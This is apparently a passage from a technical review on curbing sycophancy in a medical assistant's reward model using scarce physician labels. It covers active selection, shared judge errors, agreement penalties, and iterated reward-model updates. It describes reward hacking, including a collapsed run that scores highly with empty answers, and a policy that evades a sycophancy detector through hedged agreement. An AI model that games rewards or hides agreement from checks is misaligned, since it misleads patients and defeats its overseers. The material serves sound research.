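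They report that active selection needs as little as one-sixth of the data. This holds for training the policy directly on comparisons, where 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset, a saving of only a third. The smaller saving is the relevant one for the medical team because it plans to train a reward model.

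### Why random selection is hard to beat

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the policy generates new responses during training and learns from comparisons between them. Their active method chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest estimated reward gap. They compared this method with random selection under the same labelling budget on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, with 10,000 examples in each setting. The judge was one of three reward models or three versions of GPT-5, so these labels also came from models.

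Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of dataset, judge and policy, and active selection in the other 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between the three runs of each combination. With GPT-5 as the judge on UltraFeedback, the policy beat its starting point 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. But active selection helped some fragile models avoid collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness against a safety reward model, its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random selection and hardly changed with active selection. In one collapsed run, the policy's win rate under that reward model rose above 70%, although all 16 of its sampled answers were empty.

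Active selection also took 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds against 9. This matters when a model produces labels in moments, but hardly at all when a physician spends half an hour on each one. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only policies of up to 7 billion parameters, one active method, and two sources of prompts.

Oh and colleagues' result appears to conflict with that of Melikidze and colleagues, since both groups favoured pairs with a large reward gap. The most likely explanation is that Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's, whereas Oh and colleagues drew all candidates from a single policy, so even their most different pair may not have differed by much. If so, the medical team has less to gain from selection than ActiveUltraFeedback suggests, because each of the team's 20,000 pairs already contrasts a correction with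 an agreeing answer.

Neither experiment used human labels, and neither measured sycophancy. Ye and Benton, who counted expert judgements during training, also found no clear benefit from selecting items. Random choice therefore looks like a reasonable default, and a team that uses a more elaborate method should check that it beats random choice on the team's own data.

### Errors that no disagreement reveals

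Selecting pairs by disagreement misses sycophantic errors that both models make. Suppose the medical team's reward model and an AI judge each compare the two responses in all 20,000 false-claim pairs. They disagree on 3,000 pairs, and the reward model is wrong on half of those. They agree on the other 17,000, but in 6,000 of those both prefer the response that endorses the false claim. The reward model is therefore wrong on 7,500 pairs, or 37.5%. That rate is in line with the tilt that Shapira and colleagues measured in public reward models, which was similar across architectures.

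If the physicians are always right and spend all 3,000 labels on the disagreements, they correct 1,500 of the reward model's errors and find none of the shared ones. If they label 3,000 pairs at random instead, they can expect to correct

$$3{,}000 \times \frac{7{,}500}{20{,}000} = 1{,}125$$

errors, of which $3{,}000 \times 6{,}000/20{,}000 = 900$ are shared.

Labelling the disagreements corrects more errors, 1,500 compared with 1,125. But the AI judge was already right on all 1,500 of those pairs, so the team might have recovered many of them with a better judge or a third opinion. Only the physicians could have found the 900 shared errors. Shared errors are also likely to have common causes, such as a widespread belief about antibiotics, so the 900 examples may teach the reward model something about the remaining 5,100. If the team labelled only disagreements, it would have no sign that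 the 6,000 shared errors exist, and reinforcement learning would go on rewarding them.

Disagreement can even do worse than chance on the simple count. Let the reward model be wrong on a share $a$ of the pairs and the AI judge on a share $b$, with independent errors. Among the pairs on which they disagree, the reward model is wrong on a share

$$\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + b(1-a)}.$$

The reward model's error rate on the disagreements is higher than $a$, its error rate in a random sample, only if $b$ is below one half, meaning that the AI judge is right on most of the pairs. If the reward model were wrong on 40% of the pairs and the judge on 80%, the reward model would be wrong on only 14% of the disagreements. Labelling 3,000 of those would correct about 430 errors, compared with 1,200 from a random sample. If the two models' errors tend to coincide, the judge has to be even more accurate, provided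 the reward model is right on most pairs.

It is plausible that an AI judge could be that bad. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that AI evaluators favoured sycophantic versions of responses about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and a similar figure for reward models. The tests were not on false claims, so these percentages are not error rates for the medical team's pairs, but they are a reason not to assume that a prompted AI judge is more reliable than a reward model.

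### How often cheap judges share errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, where 0 means that errors coincide only by chance. If $n$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, together they carry about as much statistical information as

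$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. For these ten, that comes to about 3.5.

Better judges made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors overlapped. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 RewardBench pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. On a dataset of safety preferences, the three models' average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. The invented example above has a correlation of 0.68, so it is slightly pessimistic.

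Using judges from different companies did not help in this experiment. Frontier models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports stronger correlation between models from the same developer, and it too finds more correlation among more accurate models. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and models built for making decisions tended to err on the same items, so passing items from one to the other gained little.

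Hossain and colleagues did find much less overlap between frontier models and small open ones, with a correlation of 0.07. Pairing a strong judge with a weak one would therefore expose more of the strong judge's errors. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so most disagreements would come from the weak judge's mistakes, and physicians would spend much of their time confirming that the strong judge was right.

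None of these figures is specific to agreement with users, and the evidence on that is less direct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models on questions where the user suggests an answer. When a reward model otherwise got a question right, the suggestion led it to favour the wrong answer 22–55% of the time on MMLU, depending on the model, and 12–58% of the time on PlausibleQA, another set of factual questions. The rates vary so much that the five models cannot all be making the same mistakes, so comparing a susceptible model with a resistant one should reveal some of the susceptible model's errors. But these rates don't show how many errors the resistant models share.

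*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 as judges to label sycophancy in the reasoning of image-and-text models. The judges disagreed on 23.2% of single-turn cases and 19.8% of longer conversations, even though both could see the correct answer. At those rates, the medical team would have about 4,000 to 4,600 disagreements in its 20,000 pairs, more than its physicians could label. The physicians would also not check the remaining pairs, about four-fifths of the total, because the judges agreed on them.

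More opinions don't solve the problem if they all share the bias. Yang and colleagues show this with a simple model. Each new judge supports the current label 73% of the time if it is right and 27% of the time if it is wrong, but a strong enough shared bias raises support for a wrong label to 73% as well. A team that starts undecided and treats ten opinions with this bias as independent typically ends up about 99% sure of the wrong label. Yang and colleagues' method, JABER, tracks two explanations, either that the label is right or that it is wrong and a bias supports it. If the initial chance of bias was 25%, its confidence in the label levels off at 75% however many similar judges agree, and the method can then request a different kind of evidence.

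They also found a real case in which agreement carried almost no information about whether a judgement was right. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test of AI judges, further judgements supported the first one 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong.

The evidence that JABER improves labels is thin. In a test on 40 factual claims, AI models checked labels after reading the same background text, which was sometimes misleading. JABER let no wrong labels through, and a version that ignored shared bias let through one. A fixed sequence of checks, planned with the same model of bias, did as well as JABER. The test also involved no experts, since the final arbiter was another AI model that searched for its own evidence. For the medical team, the lesson is that once similar judges agree, the next useful opinion has to come from someone who doesn't share their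 bias.

### Disagreement over values

Raters can disagree without either being wrong. Two raters may both know that antibiotics don't cure colds and still differ on whether a blunt correction is better than a gentle one. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) argues more generally that variation among human labels need not be noise to remove, and its target is the full spread of human answers rather than a single true label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible reason its judges and raters differed on split pairs.

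A selection rule that looks for disagreement will collect contested pairs, and one physician's label may do little to settle them. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) treats a single person's label as one draw from the range of views in their group, so on contested questions it can be far from the group's average. It also finds that one AI estimate of a group's view was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's own labels. If the medical team wanted three physicians' opinions on each contested pair, its 3,000 labels would cover only 1,000 pairs.

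How much this matters depends on the question, since experts agree more on concrete care decisions, as in Gourabathina's study, than on whether a reply endorses the user's version of events, as in Chi's. The team could have two physicians independently label the first hundred or so disagreements. If they often differ on one type of pair, such as those about tone, the team could leave those pairs to ordinary raters, because more expert labels would mostly reflect individual taste. It could also ask the physicians separately whether the user's claim is true and which response is better, then use the first answer to find false claims that both cheap judges endorsed.

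### Reserving some labels for random items

A team can have experts label both disagreements and random items. The table uses the same invented numbers and divides the 3,000 labels between the disagreements and a random sample of the 17,000 pairs on which the reward model and the AI judge agree. The last column gives the 95% margin of error on the estimated share of agreed pairs that both get wrong. The true share is 35%.

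| Use of the 3,000 labels | Reward-model errors corrected | Shared errors among them | Margin on the shared-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on disagreements | 1,500 | 0 | No estimate |
| 2,700 disagreements, 300 agreed pairs | 1,456 | 106 | ±5.4 points |
| 2,400 disagreements, 600 agreed pairs | 1,412 | 212 | ±3.8 points |
| 1,500 of each | 1,279 | 529 | ±2.4 points |
| Random from all 20,000 pairs | 1,125 | 900 | ±1.9 points |

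Moving a tenth of the budget to agreed pairs means 44 fewer corrections, or 3% of the total, but the team learns that about a third of its apparently settled pairs are wrong. That seems clearly worthwhile. Going from 300 to 1,500 agreed pairs is harder to judge, because the benefit depends on how well the reward model generalises from the shared errors it is shown.

The random labels should therefore come first. If 300 of them reveal only a handful of shared errors, the team can be somewhat confident in using the rest on disagreements. If they reveal a hundred, the physicians can look for what those pairs have in common and label more pairs on the same topics. The team could also add the missing facts to the AI judge's instructions, which might turn some shared errors into visible disagreements.

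Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. They used 100 human-labelled examples per dataset to choose among ways of combining the judges' votes. They chose a plain majority vote on all eight factuality datasets they tried, so the trusted labels were a safeguard but did not improve the result.

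Among the pairs on which both judges agree, the team can draw most of its random labels from those where both prefer the response that sides with the user, and skip those where both prefer the correction. A shared sycophantic error can only occur in the first group, and an AI grader can often identify which response sides with the user without knowing whether the user is right. This matters most when the team hasn't already isolated the false claims and has to search all 200,000 comparisons. The sample will then include many users who were right, and the physicians must first tell them apart from users who were wrong. The team also needs to record how likely each pair was to enter the sample to estimate how common shared errors are in the full set.

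## Using expert labels to correct the reward model's bias toward agreement

If physicians read a random sample of pairs and find that most of the reward model's errors favor the answer that sides with the user, the team can correct that bias and leave the rest of the reward model unchanged. The team then has to estimate only one number, the amount by which the reward model overrates agreement.

Suppose physicians prefer the agreeing response in 5% of the pairs where the user is wrong. With 300 labels, the team could estimate the log-odds of that preference at −2.94, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.5. The reward model's gap is +0.41, so it overrates agreement by roughly 2.8 to 3.9 points. This estimate is precise enough to act on, whereas in the earlier example the reward still favoured agreement after all 3,000 labels were added to the reward data.

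### How training makes a policy more sycophantic

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction from an exact formula for how optimisation changes behaviour. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the probability that the fine-tuned policy endorses it. As before, training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. Let $M_1$ be the average multiplier for responses that endorse the belief, and $M_0$ the average for those that correct it. The trained policy then endorses the belief with probability

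$$p' = \frac{p\,M_1}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}.$$

Sycophancy increases exactly when $M_1$ is larger than $M_0$. If there is one sycophantic response scoring 0.41, one non-sycophantic response scoring 0, and $\tau = 0.1$, then $M_1$ is about 58 and $M_0$ is 1. This gives the same rise in sycophancy as before, from 50% to 98%.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears if the fine-tuned policy is already confident of the right answer, but when optimisation is this strong, the policy has to be very confident. A policy that initially endorses the belief 2% of the time ends up endorsing it 54% of the time, and one that starts at 0.1% reaches 5%.

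The experiments used three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. Endorsing responses outscored correcting ones on slightly more prompts when the user asked if the model was sure of its first answer than when the user suggested a wrong answer. A fine-tuned model was less sycophantic than a version of it that had gone through reinforcement learning. A model wrote the endorsing and correcting responses under different instructions, and the experiments did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured gap may come from higher scores for an encouraging tone.

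Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a similar effect grew during training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against an AI judge whose scoring guide emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and again with a guide that suppressed the same value. After 10 steps, models trained with the emphasising guides were 0.3 percentage points more likely to go along with claims they should have challenged than models trained with the suppressing guides. After 1,000 steps the difference was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%), and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen those values because judges applying them tended to favour sycophantic answers. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasis raised the rate for some and lowered it for others.

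### The smallest penalty that prevents the increase

Shapira and colleagues require the trained policy to endorse false beliefs no more often than the fine-tuned policy did. Many policies meet this condition, and they choose the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. They prove that the team can get this policy by training on a corrected reward:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y)\,F(x).$$

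Here $A(x,y)$ is 1 if response $y$ endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't, $F(x)$ is 1 if the belief in prompt $x$ is false and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The penalty divides the multiplier of every endorsing response by $e^{\lambda/\tau}$. Sycophancy stops increasing once this brings $M_1$ down to $M_0$, which gives

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \tau \ln\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right).$$

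In the two-response example, $\lambda = 0.1 \times \ln 58$, or about 0.41, which equals the reward gap. With this penalty, the trained policy goes back to endorsing the belief 50% of the time. Because every endorsing response loses the same amount, the penalty doesn't change how the reward model ranks two corrections, so the model keeps whatever it has learned about clarity and tone.

The condition only stops training from making the assistant worse, and an assistant that endorses half of its users' medical misconceptions is still a bad one. Reducing that rate to 5% requires a larger penalty, with a $\lambda$ of about 0.70.

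Comparing average scores can give the wrong penalty when there are many possible responses. Suppose every correction scores 0.3, while 90% of endorsing responses score 0 and 10% score 1. Corrections score higher on average (0.3 against 0.1), and with $\tau = 1$ no penalty is necessary. With $\tau = 0.1$, the rare high-scoring responses dominate $M_1$, and a policy that started by endorsing the belief 50% of the time would end up doing so 99% of the time. The formula then gives a penalty of 0.47. The team must therefore sample enough endorsing responses to find the rare high-scoring ones, and recalculate the penalty if it changes how strongly it optimises the policy.

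Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of work, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive one shared penalty, which keeps the average rate of endorsement from rising. But endorsement can still rise sharply on some topics if it falls on others. Suppose the reward gap in favour of agreement is 0.2 on questions about infections and 0.8 on questions about nutrition, with equally many of each, and the policy starts by endorsing 50% of the false claims on both topics. A shared penalty of 0.5 keeps the average at 50%, but the trained policy endorses 5% of the false claims about infections and 95% of those about nutrition.

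Reward models' bias toward agreement varies between subjects. In *One Bias After Another*, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI switched to the user's wrong answer on 26.5% of the PlausibleQA questions that it otherwise got right, and on 75.6% of such school mathematics questions.

A larger penalty works better for this. With a penalty of 1.1, the policy would endorse about 5% of the false nutrition claims and almost none of the false claims about infections. Penalising agreement too heavily does little harm when the user is wrong, so the exact size of the penalty matters less than knowing when to apply it.

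The formula for $\lambda$ doesn't require any expert preferences. The scores come from the reward model, and an AI grader can often supply $A(x,y)$, so the team needs its physicians mainly for $F(x)$, to judge whether the user's belief is false.

### Telling warranted agreement from unwarranted

Suppose users state a medical belief in 1,000 prompts, and 800 of them are right. The fine-tuned policy agrees with 90% of the users who are right and 50% of those who are wrong. Agreement scores 0.5 higher than disagreement when the user is right and 0.41 higher when the user is wrong, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The table shows the results of a penalty of 0.7. The last row uses an imperfect check that flags 90% of the false beliefs and 5% of the true ones.

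| Where the penalty applies | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 99.9% | 98% | 80% |
| To all agreement | 55% | 5% | 63% |
| Only to agreement with false beliefs | 99.9% | 5% | 99% |
| To agreement with flagged beliefs | 98% | 14% | 95% |

The blunt penalty almost eliminates sycophancy, but it makes the assistant less accurate than it was with no penalty, because the assistant now contradicts nearly half of the users who were right. A test made up only of false beliefs would show the drop in sycophancy but not this loss of accuracy. Even the imperfect check avoids most of the damage, but a very large penalty would make each of its false alarms more harmful. At a penalty of 1.1, the policy would agree with only 2% of the correct users whom the check wrongly flagged, compared with 55% at 0.7.

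Judging a belief should also be quicker than comparing two full answers, and the team can reuse the verdict. Once a physician has confirmed that antibiotics don't cure colds, the penalty can apply to every prompt in which a user says they do. The team could group similar claims and send physicians the most common ones first. Rare claims and claims that depend on the patient would still need individual attention. For example, whether it is safe to stop a drug may depend on the dose and what else the patient takes.

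Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis of preference data suggests that warranted agreement is common. Preferred responses leaned toward agreement on correct factual claims by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. In the same three datasets, preferred responses went along with claims that called for a challenge more often than the alternatives did, but only by 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. They were also less likely to challenge users who didn't deserve it, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points.

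So raters had good reasons for much of their preference for agreement. A reward model trained on the same data might still learn to reward agreement in general, even with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the data to test it. If they are right, the bias could arise even when raters have judged most pairs well, and it would be better to subtract the bias only where the user is wrong than to distrust the raters in general.

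They recommend measuring how strongly the data favours agreement for each kind of claim, then reweighting the data before training. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. A penalty tuned on one comparison dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

### How well agreement detectors work

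Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader is a language model that first assesses how well supported the user's claim is, then places the response in one of seven categories, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags responses that should have challenged the claim but didn't. Experts labelled 126 cases. The researchers put 27 of these in the grader's instructions and tested it on the other 99, where it matched the experts about 93% of the time. With only 99 test cases, that figure is fairly uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%.

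The five experts who provided those 99 labels were experienced in interpreting policies on how AI systems should behave. That experience qualifies them to decide whether a reply gives in to the user, but not whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. The medical team would want physicians to judge the medical claims, and perhaps other people to judge the borderline replies.

The direction of the grader's errors matters more for a penalty than its overall accuracy. Three of the researchers labelled another 299 responses. The grader flagged all 131 that the majority considered inappropriate agreement, but it also flagged 24 of the 168 acceptable ones (14%). If 5% of a policy's responses were inappropriate agreement and the error rates stayed the same, the grader would correctly flag 50 of every 1,000 responses and wrongly flag about 136, so nearly three quarters of the penalties would fall on acceptable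 answers. A team could reduce these wrong penalties by penalising only explicit validation, or by having experts label more of the flagged responses and adjusting the grader's threshold.

Another kind of detector uses the reward model's internal activations. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to recognise sycophantic answers. They used 80% of their 398 labelled examples for training, and the best probe classified 94% of the rest correctly. They then subtracted its output, multiplied by a constant, from the reward.

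Their first training data consisted of opinion questions, on which any agreement with the user counted as sycophantic, so the probe learned to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. They fixed this by adding film reviews whose sentiment was known, and counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user had misread the review. The sentiment labels came from an existing dataset. In medicine, the equivalent examples would have to come from physicians, but the experiment suggests that a few hundred could be enough to train a probe.

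Papadatos and Freedman tested the correction on UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters. They asked another model for comments on 300 poems, saying that the user either liked or disliked the poem, and picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses. Choosing from more responses made the comments depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, but less under the corrected one. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, the original reward already reduced this dependence, and the correction reduced it further.

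They scaled the penalty so that it varied three quarters as much as the reward across several responses to the same prompt. A rule like this is necessary because reward models score on very different scales. In *One Bias After Another*, the average gap between good and bad answers on a standard test ranged from 2.8 to 20.2 points across four recent reward models. A penalty of 0.7 would be substantial for the model with the smallest gap and negligible for the one with the largest.

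The poem test measured how positive the comments were, not whether they were accurate. One of the probe's four training sets also consisted of similar comments on poems. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the correction made anything else worse, and left that trade-off to later work.

*One Bias After Another* fills part of that gap, with less encouraging results. The researchers took the average activation of a reward model when an answer agreed with the user, subtracted the average when it disagreed, and removed the resulting direction from the model's activations before it scored an answer. They used about 500 examples for most datasets. The same method worked well on simpler faults. On average, the five reward models had been 9 to 31 points less accurate when the correct answer expressed uncertainty, and the correction brought this difference to within 4 points of zero. It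 barely changed their accuracy on a general test.

For agreement, the method behaved like the blunt penalty in the table. Across five reward models and four datasets, the tendency to side with users who were wrong fell significantly in 12 of the 20 combinations and rose in one. But the tendency to side with users who were right, on questions the reward model had got wrong by itself, fell significantly in 17. On MMLU, the rate at which the Allen Institute's model sided with wrong users fell from 50% to 36%, and the rate for right users fell from 83% to 37%.

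They also tested whether a linear classifier could use the activations to tell the two kinds of agreement apart. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, depending on the reward model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models apparently don't represent the difference in a form that a simple probe can detect reliably. Papadatos and Freedman's probe did better, perhaps because it used a middle layer, or because film reviews are easier than exam questions. Either way, a medical team should not expect a probe to supply knowledge that the reward model lacks. A probe might detect agreement, and the team could then use the physicians' verdicts to decide when to penalise it.

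Developers can also overcorrect without noticing. *One Bias After Another* reports that several newer reward models, trained on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers, penalise length. The Allen Institute's model preferred a correct answer over an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% when it was wordy. A team that penalises agreement should therefore have experts label replies to users who were right, and check that the assistant still agrees with those users.

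### What the penalty can miss

A policy under optimisation may keep agreeing in ways that the detector doesn't recognise. Shapira and colleagues consider this the main practical difficulty, because users often imply their views and a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. The sycophantic reply mentions various theories and describes the science as "still debated", without saying either that the user is right or that the evidence is strongly against the claim.

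A rare behaviour that the detector misses can become the policy's usual behaviour. Suppose a fine-tuned policy openly endorses a false belief 45% of the time, hedges in this way 5% of the time and corrects the user 50% of the time. Open agreement scores 0.41 above correction, and hedged agreement scores 0.3 above it. The detector catches only open agreement, which incurs a penalty of 0.7, and $\tau$ is 0.1.

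| | Open agreement | Hedged agreement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned policy | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| After training, no penalty | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| After training, with the penalty | 2% | 66% | 33% |

The penalty reduces how often the policy goes along with the false belief from 98% of the time to about two thirds, which is still more often than before training. The detector overstates this improvement, showing a drop in sycophancy from 94% to 2%.

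Papadatos and Freedman's results provide little evidence about this risk. They chose among at most 32 responses from an unchanged model, so an evasive reply that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts would almost never have been available. Reinforcement learning can make such a reply common. Their probe may be harder to evade than a grader that reads only the text, because the policy would have to find wording that changes the reward model's activations, but they did not train a policy against the probe.

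The penalty also misses some forms of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues' version covers the endorsement of false beliefs, so it doesn't apply when an assistant praises a user's poor diet plan or tells an anxious user that their relatives are being unreasonable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes tests of twelve models in which sycophancy separated into distinct linguistic and emotional biases, each of which grew with the model's capability. If these results hold, the reward model may have several faults of different sizes, and each additional fault the team has to account for weakens the argument for estimating a single number.

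People may also use the assistant in circumstances that differ from those in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models with and without a one-paragraph description of the user before the question. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person had little effect. The users were synthetic, so the increase may be smaller in ordinary use. Even so, a team whose assistant remembers its users should include such descriptions in the prompts it uses to set and test the penalty.

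The team can look for evasion with relatively few labels. After training, physicians could read 50 replies that the detector passed as acceptable, all to users with false beliefs. In the example above, about 33 of the 50 would be hedged agreement, and the team could add them to the detector's training data and train the policy again. The first labels cannot reveal evasion because they cover responses from a policy that had no reason to avoid the detector. If each round turns up a new kind of agreement, repeatedly updating the whole reward model with fresh expert labels would probably work better than adding more penalties.

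## An experiment that counted expert judgements during training

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this kind of repeated updating and counted the expert judgements it required. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert, and the tasks were writing short stories and planning research experiments, so the experiment did not measure sycophancy. But the medical team has the same basic problem of more responses than its experts can judge.

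For the stories, the policy was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the expert was Claude Opus 4.1. The policy wrote stories of about 1,000 words on 500 suggested topics. For the research plans, the policy was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the expert was Claude Opus 4.5. The policy read one of about 300 proposals for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment. In both settings, the expert wrote a detailed critique of each response and then scored it out of 100. One critique with its score counts as one sample. The reward model started as a copy of the policy's model and was prompted to grade in the same way.

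To find out what unlimited expert supervision would achieve, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 samples. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The performance gap recovered is the share of that rise that a cheaper method achieves:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{R - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{max}} - R_{\text{start}}}.$$

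Here $R$ is the expert's average score for the policy under test, $R_{\text{start}}$ is the score before training, and $R_{\text{max}}$ is the score after direct training. Recovering 80% of the gap on stories means gaining about 31 points. $R_{\text{max}}$ depends partly on the researchers' judgement, because longer training made the policy's outputs lose their variety and they chose by hand when to stop.

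With no expert feedback in the reward model, training recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on plans before over-optimisation began. This baseline still needed the expert to score the policy every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could pick the best version.

### The training loop

The policy trains against the reward model for a while, ideally until over-optimisation begins. The expert then judges fresh responses from the current policy, the researchers use those judgements to update the reward model, and training continues. Ye and Benton tried updating the reward model in two ways, by changing its grading instructions and by fine-tuning its weights.

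The main prompting method for stories worked as follows:

1. The expert model read ten stories with its own grades and the reward model's grades, and wrote a rubric to bring the two closer together. The researchers generated 20 such rubrics.
2. The reward model used each rubric to grade 800 stories that the expert had also graded. The three rubrics that agreed best with the expert together became the reward.
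3. The policy trained for 50 steps, and the expert graded 100 new stories.
4. If the expert's average score had not fallen significantly, the policy trained for another 50 steps. Otherwise, the process began again with new rubrics.

Fine-tuning, the simpler method, trained the reward model to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, starting with a large batch of responses from the untrained policy. Then, at a fixed interval of training steps, the expert graded a smaller batch from the current policy, and the reward model was trained on those critiques and scores too. The researchers did not have to detect over-optimisation before each update, because the fine-tuned reward models were more resistant to it and the exact interval mattered little.

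### What the samples achieved

Rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap on stories with about 3,000 samples, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. On plans, they also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer samples. But the reward model had already reached 39% on plans with the expert's original instructions, so the rubrics added nothing there. Most of the gain on stories came before the second round of rubrics. Ye and Benton think prompt changes have less and less effect on the reward model's judgement once the policy has trained against it.

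Putting a few of the expert's graded examples in the prompt worked only for stories, and only when each topic had its own examples. This approach recovered around 35% with about 5,000 samples.

Fine-tuning recovered much more:

| Task | Version | Samples for the first fit | Samples per update | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories | Light | 9,000 | 4,500 | About 80% |
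| Stories | Ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Plans | Heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans | Light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% |

On stories, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with 3 times fewer samples than direct training, and about 80% of it with up to 20 times fewer. On plans, it recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer. If direct training took about 150,000 samples, the reductions on stories would be consistent with three updates, which use a total of 50,000 samples in the heavy version and 7,500 in the ultra-light version.

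The lighter versions fell short on stories mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, and better settings might have prevented that. If so, the light version's extra samples provided very little benefit.

In a further test, the researchers used the reward model from each round to train a new policy from the beginning. The second- and third-round models recovered the full gap, but the first-round model did not. All of the models agreed with the expert about equally well on responses from the untrained policy. The later models agreed better on responses from after several hundred steps of training, presumably because their updates had included responses that only a partly trained policy produces. They were also trained on more samples in total, which may account for some of the difference.

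For the medical team, this supports holding some labels back for answers that become common only during training, such as hedged agreement.

### The cost of knowing when to stop

The prompting methods used most of their samples to track over-optimisation and choose between reward models. Writing a rubric took ten graded stories, choosing among the 20 candidates took 800, and each check on the policy took another 100. The same 800 were used to compare all the rubrics, so trying more rubrics did not increase the number needed to choose between them.

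Choosing well requires measuring how closely a reward model agrees with the expert. Ye and Benton did this by correlating the advantages computed from their scores. A response's advantage is its score minus the average score for other responses to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning makes responses with positive advantages more common. A reward model can therefore score every story too high without harm, as long as it ranks the stories on each topic as the expert would.

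For a small training step of size $\eta$, the expected change in the expert's average score is roughly

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}} \times A_{\text{reward model}}\right],$$

where $A$ is the advantage. If the reward model tends to favour the responses that the expert favours, the change is positive. Measuring the correlation cleanly took on the order of 1,000 samples.

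Even a clean measurement of the correlation didn't reliably predict whether training would help. Among similar reward models, those with a higher initial correlation usually improved the policy more. But the approximation was too optimistic, and in most cases it predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. The researchers suggest this happens because quality can collapse suddenly, for example when responses become incoherent or far too long. Correlation is useful for choosing between reward models, but a team still has to read the policy's responses.

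If the medical team checked the policy with 100 physician labels every 50 steps, 500 steps of training would use 1,000 labels, a third of the supply. Each check would also be fairly imprecise. If the true endorsement rate were 20%, the margin of error on 100 replies to false claims would be about 8 points, so the team could notice a rise to 40% but not a rise to 25%.

Skipping the checks is risky because an over-optimised policy is hard to repair. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this over four rounds of labelling and training, mostly with eight random seeds per method. A large reward model provided the preference labels in place of humans, and each round added labels for 1,000 instructions. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover once they had over-optimised. Restarting from the fine-tuned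 policy in every round and training the reward model on all the labels collected so far was safer.

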